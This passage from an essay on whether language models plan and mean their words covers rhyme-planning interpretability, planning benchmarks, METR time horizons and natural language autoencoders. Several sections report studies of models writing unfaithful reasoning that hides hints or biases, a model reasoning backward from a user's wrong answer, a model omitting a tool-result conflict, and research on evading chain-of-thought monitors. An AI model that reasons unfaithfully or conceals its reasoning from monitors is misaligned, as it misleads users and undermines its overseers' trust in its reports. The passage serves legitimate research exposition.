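The indirect evidence is mixed. Maar and colleagues found that chat versions of models generally scored higher on planning than versions with only pretraining. But the chat versions were also better at rhyming and had been through several kinds of training, so the difference may have little to do with learning from their own text. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, Qwen models with only pretraining were slightly better at choosing "an", while the chat versions were much better at choosing "is". Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried another remedy, training models to predict several tokens at once. On the longer routes, this raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, and the amounts of information about each stop in the hidden states at the prompt became slightly more even. But they found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training across their tasks.

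On-policy training could also make text look better planned without any internal planning, as with the model that learned to begin its stories with "Once" because those stories earned higher rewards. To test whether this training makes a model plan further ahead, researchers could change the hidden states at the same early position in versions of the model from before and after training, then compare how much of the later text changes to fit.

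## Written plans and long tasks

The rhyme experiments found plans that reached at most about one line ahead. Yet chatbots can write ten-step plans on request, and AI agents finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day. If an agent writes a plan and the finished program works, it seems odd to say a reader imagined the planning.

### Stacking blocks

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is a prominent critic of the idea that language models plan. His group tests models on puzzles like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. In one of these, Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If you start by putting B on C, you bury A under two blocks. If you move C aside and put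 A on B, you have to take A off again before you can move B. The shortest solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and the same moves fail in any other order.

A program checks each answer, so a generous reader can't fill in what is missing. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave the models of the time up to 600 of these puzzles. They also disguised the puzzles by renaming the actions and objects. For example, picking up a block became "attack" and putting it down became "succumb". The rules stayed the same, and ordinary planning software is unaffected by the change.

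| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |

These scores are for prompts without a worked example. With one example, the best score on the disguised puzzles was 4.3%. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably doing "approximate retrieval", piecing together an answer from similar plans in their training text. People would find the disguised puzzles harder too, but someone with a pencil could work out that "attack" behaves like "pick up". Scores near zero suggest these models weren't working from the rules.

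Models can look better at planning when people help them. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its questioners gave without realising. A user who knows the solution and keeps asking the model to try again until it gets there is steering it. This goes beyond ordinary projection, because the user has contributed part of the plan. Kambhampati adds that people easily mistake general advice for a plan they could carry out. A wedding plan can look complete if nobody has to follow it exactly, and people who bought travel guides written by models discovered on their trips that the guides were not plans they could follow.

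### The same amount of calculation for every token

Kambhampati and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on test scores. A system that takes constant time to produce each token, they write, "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Suppose you ask a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, and it has to answer yes or no immediately. A program that searches for a proof will find one eventually if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't. The model answers after the same amount of calculation whether the question is easy or very hard. (Longer prompts do take more calculation, but harder ones of the same length don't.)

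This rules out an open-ended search before each token, but a fixed amount of calculation can be enough for a small problem. A chess program that always looks three moves ahead is still looking ahead, and choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" involves few options.

The argument is also much weaker against a model that writes out its reasoning. Each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. So it can use fifty tokens on an easy puzzle and fifty thousand on a hard one. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this in a footnote, saying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That's true, but it limits their argument to models that answer straight away.

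Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their working at length before they answer, did much better on the same puzzles. In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguised puzzles had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have seen some in training, but it also solved 37.3% of a version that used random strings as names.

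In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used harder problems from the competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse when the names in the problems were disguised, but the drop was smaller than researchers had reported for earlier models.

Kambhampati and colleagues were therefore wrong that language models can't produce working plans by themselves, at least when the models are allowed to write out their reasoning. Models still do better when a problem uses familiar names, which fits the idea that retrieval plays some part, although people also do better on familiar problems. The point about guarantees also holds, because LAMA's method ensures that its plans follow the rules it was given, whereas someone has to check a language model's plan.

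Kambhampati and colleagues recommend building that check into the system. A model proposes plans, separate programs look for faults, and the model tries again. GPT-4 couldn't do the checking itself. When they had it colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, it sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it, and moved on to a wrong one. Coding agents now work in a similar loop of writing code, running tests and reading the error messages, so when they produce a good program, it is partly because of the tests.

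### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of how well agents do at longer work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is:

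probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6 (invented numbers). The agent then has a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 77% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 64-hour task. For an 80% chance, the task can be little more than three hours long.

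A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. When agents complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people are new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time.

METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

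The trend is more certain than any particular time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

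Results on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation from METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for work inside the company. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the longer figure, which was reconstructed from models' scores on another index. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result.

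METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only if you know what you have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. The distinction matters for planning because an agent doing the debugging has to fit together steps that may be hours apart in human time.

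### What a working program proves

A reader can supply a missing connection between ideas in an essay without noticing, but a computer can't do this when it runs a program. If one file defines a function with two inputs and another file calls it with three, the program will normally crash, however sensible both files look. So when a large program passes its tests, its parts must fit together. Bender and colleagues' claim that readers supply the coherence doesn't explain why the parts fit, because the tests would pass even if nobody had read the code.

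It's harder to say what this proves about planning. You can get out of many mazes without knowing the way, by keeping one hand on the wall. Someone watching from above might think you knew the way, because you reach the exit and recover from every dead end. An agent that runs the tests, fixes the first error and runs them again could write a working program in much the same way, because an agent that recovers well from mistakes has less need to foresee them. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

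Trial and error works less well when the effects of an early choice appear only much later. The first file in a program may determine how the program stores data, and a poor choice might pass every test until somebody asks for a feature that the format can't support. If agents reliably made good choices in such cases without error messages to guide them, that would be better evidence that they look ahead. An overall success rate combines these tasks with ones that an agent can solve by fixing one error after another.

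Agents have done less well when they had to decide what to aim for. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In the November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. When a task comes with automatic tests, a person has already decided what counts as success, which is often a large part of planning.

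An interpretationist may not care how an agent chooses its steps, as long as assuming it has a plan predicts what it will do. Someone who thinks a plan must cause the later steps will want to know whether the written plan had any effect on them.

### Does the written plan guide the work?

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes loses orders, and an agent has to repair it. The agent first writes that it will reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it and run the tests. Then it does those things in that order.

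The written plan may have steered the work, since the model can attend to it at every later token. If so, secretly removing the testing step from the plan should make the agent less likely to run the tests. But running tests after a repair is so common in the training text that the agent might well have done it anyway. The plan would then be an accurate forecast with no influence on the work, like telling your family that you are going to have breakfast and then brush your teeth.

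The agent might also have a plan that it never writes down. Its hidden states could already represent the payment code as the likely cause while it is still writing that it will look for the cause. To find out, you'd have to change those states and see whether the agent searched somewhere else. One job can combine these possibilities. For example, the written plan might lead the agent to run the tests, while a hidden state determines where it looks first.

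Most of the relevant experiments are about reasoning that leads to a short answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they showed the models multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A), then gave them a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible reasons for it. One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally the model explained that Rooney is a footballer and that the eighteen is part of a football pitch. When the pattern favoured "implausible", it said that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

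Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of internal planning. They argue that the model must represent the suggested answer before it writes the reasons, and then writes reasons that lead to it. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow from the text alone. The pattern might have made each sentence a little more favourable to (A) without any hidden state representing (A) as the conclusion, just as a program can reach a rhyme by looking up one word at a time.

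The Anthropic team that traced the rhyme in "rabbit" found a clearer case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model had no calculator. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. The team traced the features behind "0.8" and found that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so the answer should have been 3.

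The written reasoning runs from the cosine to the answer, but the model had calculated the cosine from the answer. This resembles the combination of forward and backward planning that researchers look for in couplets, since a hidden state representing the final 4 shaped an earlier number to fit it. But it is an easier case than a rhyme because the user had supplied the 4. A reader would be right to think the text was heading for a particular conclusion, but wrong to take the written steps as how the model got there.

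Training models to reason at length didn't remove the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. They then checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

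Reasoning that leaves out one cause of an answer can still affect that answer. A student who glances at a neighbour's answer may then do the sum properly, and might have changed her mind if it had come out differently. The difficulty of using the hint also matters. Emmons and colleagues (2025) repeated tests of this kind in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, but made the target behaviour difficult enough that the models needed to reason it through in writing, and the models then exposed what they were doing.

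Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about constant time should lead us to expect this. If a model can work out an answer in the calculation for a single token, it doesn't need the written steps, and they may not affect the answer. Otherwise, it has to put intermediate results in the text, and later tokens depend on them. The argument was meant to show that models can't plan, but it also gives us a reason to think that they rely on at least some of their written reasoning to solve hard problems.

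However, written steps can help a model without meaning what they seem to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and others trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. They trained other models on steps unrelated to the maze being solved, and these models did about as well. A reader who took the unrelated steps for a search would be projecting, even if the steps helped the model. These models learned only from mazes, so the result may not apply to chatbots, which have also learned from people's explanations.

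### False first steps

Even a plan that guides a model at the start may not last. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a model begins with a plan distorted by its general expectations and corrects it as it writes. They express this with Bayes' rule:

P(continuation | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | continuation) × P(continuation)

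The last term is how likely the continuation is before the model takes the prompt into account, and the term before it is how well the continuation fits the prompt. A person's prompt differs slightly from text the model writes itself, so Yan and colleagues think the model is less certain what would fit and relies more on its general expectations. As the model's own words accumulate, the context becomes more familiar and the prompt has more influence.

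They tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They drew 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked the model to continue the list. They then repeated this with 64 of the model's own numbers as the examples. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real examples and 9.4 after its own. Within a list, the early numbers were usually too low and the later ones settled near the true average. Qwen's first numbers were closer to the true average, and the differences between the two conditions were small enough to be chance.

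In another experiment, the models listed 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Yan and colleagues used the hidden states to predict the number that came eight tokens later. The predictions improved as the list went on, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that shifts at first and then settles. But they had switched off random sampling, and models often repeat themselves without it. Once a list repeats, you can predict its later numbers from its earlier ones, as with the model that counted in twos. They also didn't change any hidden states to see whether the later numbers changed.

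The lists show that the start of a model's output can be a poor guide to the rest, and that its own text can pull it back on course. It is an open question whether this happens to an agent's plan over hours of work. One way to test this would be to delete the original plan from the agent's text after it has worked for a while. If the agent carried on as before, its work so far would be guiding it more than the plan.

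## Does planning a word amount to meaning something by it?

Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of its couplet about the carrot, it had a hidden state for "rabbit", and that state affected the words leading up to the rhyme. If a person did this, we'd say she had rabbits in mind and meant to mention one. To say the same of the model, we'd have to show that the state is about rabbits and that the plan is something like an intention. We'd also have to trust the label, because a hidden state is a list of numbers and researchers supplied the word "rabbit".

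### How a hidden state gets its label

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that included the couplet, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) labelled features mostly by reading passages in which a feature was active and looking for what the passages had in common. Researchers can also check which words a feature makes more probable.

Someone who finds a theme in a set of passages could be imagining it, as the students did when they saw triangles chase each other. One of the features in the study seemed to be for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, as in 36 + 59. But it was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where there is nothing obvious to add. Volume 36 of this journal came out in 1995, so the year is 36 plus 1959. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end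 in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The sum of two such numbers ends in 8, and there would be no reason to expect that digit if the researchers had only imagined the addition.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured such effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The features also belong to a 30-million-feature approximation of Claude that leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, so a "rabbit" feature might be partly a product of the approximation.

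Researchers built such approximations because a model's own neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons using automated descriptions and the passages that activated them most. They could steer models with these neurons about as well as with vectors trained for the purpose. If they are right, labels can describe the model itself rather than an approximation of it, though the words in the labels would still come from a reader.

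### Hidden states turned into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had a language model write the descriptions. They start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes in a single hidden state in place of a word and produces a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, takes in only those paragraphs and has to reproduce the hidden state. Training tries to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

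loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the hidden state, V(h) is the verbaliser's text, and R is the reconstructor, which turns the text back into a list of numbers. The squared error for one state is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in h and those in the reconstructed list. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which favours descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

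The team reports how much of the variation among hidden states survives the round trip:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − average h‖²

In an invented example, guessing the average hidden state every time gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The share is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The team's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry most of what distinguishes one hidden state from another.

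The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

The way training begins is more worrying. A verbaliser produces nonsense when it is first given a hidden state in place of a word, so the team began by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to read a piece of text and identify what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. Training on these summaries alone brought the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating a reader's guesses about a model's thoughts, which is very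 close to projection. Later training corrects those guesses only where they make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

They tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the line about the carrot. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit several times and "habit" as well. To find out whether this mattered to the poem, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then put the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a vector, Δ, which they added to the hidden state at the newline:

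new hidden state = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. The original line ended in "a starving rabbit", but after the change the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Once α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced the whole hidden state with the reconstructed one, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

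Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem, and a second experiment avoids it. The prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one hidden state and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the description captured something about the model's situation as well as its next word. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

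The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of the couplet quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens.

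Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that claims about the model's reasoning could also be invented, and these are harder to check. That Opus 4.6 had a rabbit in mind is a claim about its reasoning, so the half-successful steering is better evidence for it than the description.

Even an accurate description of a model's hidden states can lead a reader to see a plan that may not exist. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to deception, but only at the answer itself, not at the tokens before it. The researchers therefore think the model registered the mismatch when it gave the answer and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

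Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants to monitor hidden states because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But the December update describes the methods as still too unreliable to be the company's main safeguard.

Researchers who label a state "rabbit" may be projecting, but they can test whether they are. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the label passed, though the test only concerned which words the model would write. This limitation is easy to see in another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads a hidden state as a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens partly by filtering out spurious words, but even a perfect reading of "rabbit" would leave open whether the state concerned a word or an animal.

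### The string, the sound or the animal

In 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who didn't speak French, won the French-language Scrabble world championship after memorising a list of permitted words. Good Scrabble players often hold back letters for a word they hope to play later. Richards could have planned to play "lapin" and saved its five letters without knowing that it means "rabbit".

The model's plan could similarly be about the six letters of "rabbit". It could also be about a sound, since the features for "rabbit" became active partly because the word rhymes with "grab it". The model has never heard a rhyme, but text contains plenty of evidence about which words rhyme. Or the plan could be about an animal with long ears.

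The "rabbit" features must represent more than the word's letters and sound. When Lindsey and colleagues injected them into a poem about rain, the next line was "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Hares are similar to rabbits, but "hare" isn't spelled like "rabbit" and doesn't rhyme with it, so a plan to write the six letters of "rabbit" wouldn't explain the choice. In another poem, the injection produced pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

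Lindsey and colleagues found more evidence of this sort when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the calculation that the three languages seemed to share, and 20 of them were active in all three. They then replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English prompt, and the model answered with an opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. These features can't stand for an English string, because the French and Chinese prompts didn't contain one.

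The languages don't share all their features. Only ten of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts. The first and last layers work mostly with features specific to one language, and the overlap is greatest in the middle layers. English is also a kind of default, since the shared features for largeness tend to push harder towards "large" or "big" than towards the equivalent words in other languages.

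Shared features still don't determine what the words refer to. A bilingual dictionary connects "small" with "petit" without connecting either to anything small, and Harnad's learner would be no better off with two dictionaries than with one. People use the two words in similar ways, so a model can predict text in both languages more efficiently if it treats the words alike.

The experiment shows that the state isn't only about an English word. It could be about a pattern that several languages have in common, or about size. For Piantadosi and Hill, having the right pattern would already be a large part of having the concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what training selected the state for. A poem is a hard case for their view because raters presumably reward a couplet for its rhyme and charm, regardless of what it implies about rabbits. But the model may use the same features to answer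 questions about what rabbits eat. If training selected the features because they helped the model get those answers right, they could keep that function when the model uses them in a poem.

### Is the plan an intention?

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose you decide on Monday to visit your sister on Saturday. You stop weighing up whether to go, and you won't reopen the question unless something changes. You also fit other plans around the visit by turning down a lunch invitation for Saturday and working out when to buy petrol. If you merely wanted to see your sister, you might do none of this.

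The plan for the couplet doesn't clearly settle which word will end the line. At the newline, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, although the line could end in only one of them. Bratman describes someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, so he can't rationally intend to hit both, even though he is aiming at each. Bratman concludes that you can aim at something without intending it. The "rabbit" features look more like one of the player's two aims than like a decision. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

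It's also unclear whether the plan persists in Bratman's sense. The "rabbit" features were active only at the newline, though later positions could still draw on them through attention. Similarly, a note to yourself can last all week without showing that you would stick to your decision if someone questioned it. To test for persistence, researchers could insert a few words in the middle of the line that fit "habit" better than "rabbit" and see whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit".

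Backward planning matches Bratman's account most closely. The model wrote "like a starving" because those words lead to "rabbit", much as you buy petrol because you are going to see your sister. But a person's intentions also have to be consistent with each other, and "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Someone who intended to write a rhyming couplet would have rejected "mouse", but Opus 4.6 often wrote towards it. Because the researchers had forced the word on the model, this may only show that strong steering can override its other aims.

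Bratman's standard is demanding for a single word. People rarely settle on a noun in advance and defend it against alternatives, yet they mean what they say. His account better fits an agent that spends hours repairing software, where an early decision has to hold through many later ones. There is some evidence that models have states suited to this role. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that a model can report, control and flexibly reason with a small part of its internal activity, while much more goes on automatically. A plan in that small part could shape other plans, as Bratman's intentions do, but a planned rhyme that affects only one line needn't be held there.

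Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less for an implicit intention. A representation has to lead to the speaker's words, as when Sita's thought about an animal leads her to say "bat". They add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the system behind the representation must both direct behaviour and describe something. The steering experiments are good evidence that the "rabbit" state directs what the model writes. Whether it also describes anything is part of the earlier question about grounding.

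Even a state that was about rabbits would be only part of a thought. Sita says a bat is stuck in the window because she believes one is. In the couplet, the order seems reversed, with "rabbit" chosen first and something to say about it found afterwards. A human poet might also pick "rabbit" for the rhyme and only then think of comparing a man's hunger to a rabbit's. But by the time she writes the line, she has had that thought and means it. To show the same for the model, researchers would need to find a state that represents the whole comparison and leads to the line.

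An example with no planning gives better evidence of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". This was the next word, so the model didn't have to prepare for it. Features for Texas became active, although "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced them with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", but this still looks a lot like consulting a memory of a place, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model doesn't have.

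One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own examples shows that a speaker can also choose a word in advance without having a particular meaning in mind. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind of bat. Later she tells a friend, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." She may have decided to say "bat" long before she reached the word. But they hold that its meaning in her report depends on what the first speaker intended, and that Sita probably doesn't know exactly what she has reported. They think such cases are rare and deny that a model can defer to anyone in this way.

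### Four combinations

Planning a word is separate from having a state about the thing the word names, so something can do both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Chooses the word in advance | Doesn't choose it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Connects the word with rabbits** | A poet who keeps rabbits works towards "rabbit" at the end of a line | A toddler sees a rabbit and blurts out "rabbit" |
| **Doesn't connect the word with rabbits** | A Scrabble champion who knows no French saves letters for "lapin" | An ant leaves a trail that happens to look like "rabbit" |

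You could change either answer without changing the other. If the champion learned French, "lapin" would be about rabbits for him, but he would still save his letters the same way. If the toddler grew up and began to prepare her sentences, she would plan the word "rabbit", but it would still be about the same animals.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet belongs in the left-hand column and "Austin" in the right-hand column. The row for each depends on what gives a hidden state its content, which more experiments on rhyme wouldn't decide. The small models that found routes between numbered points are easier to place. If they planned their routes at all, they belong with the Scrabble champion, because their numbers didn't stand for places outside the puzzle.

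A word can have a meaning even if it belongs in the bottom row. "Lapin" is French for "rabbit" whether or not the champion knows it, so a spectator who sees the word on the board and thinks of rabbits is reading it correctly. She would be projecting only if she took the word as evidence of what he thinks or feels about rabbits.
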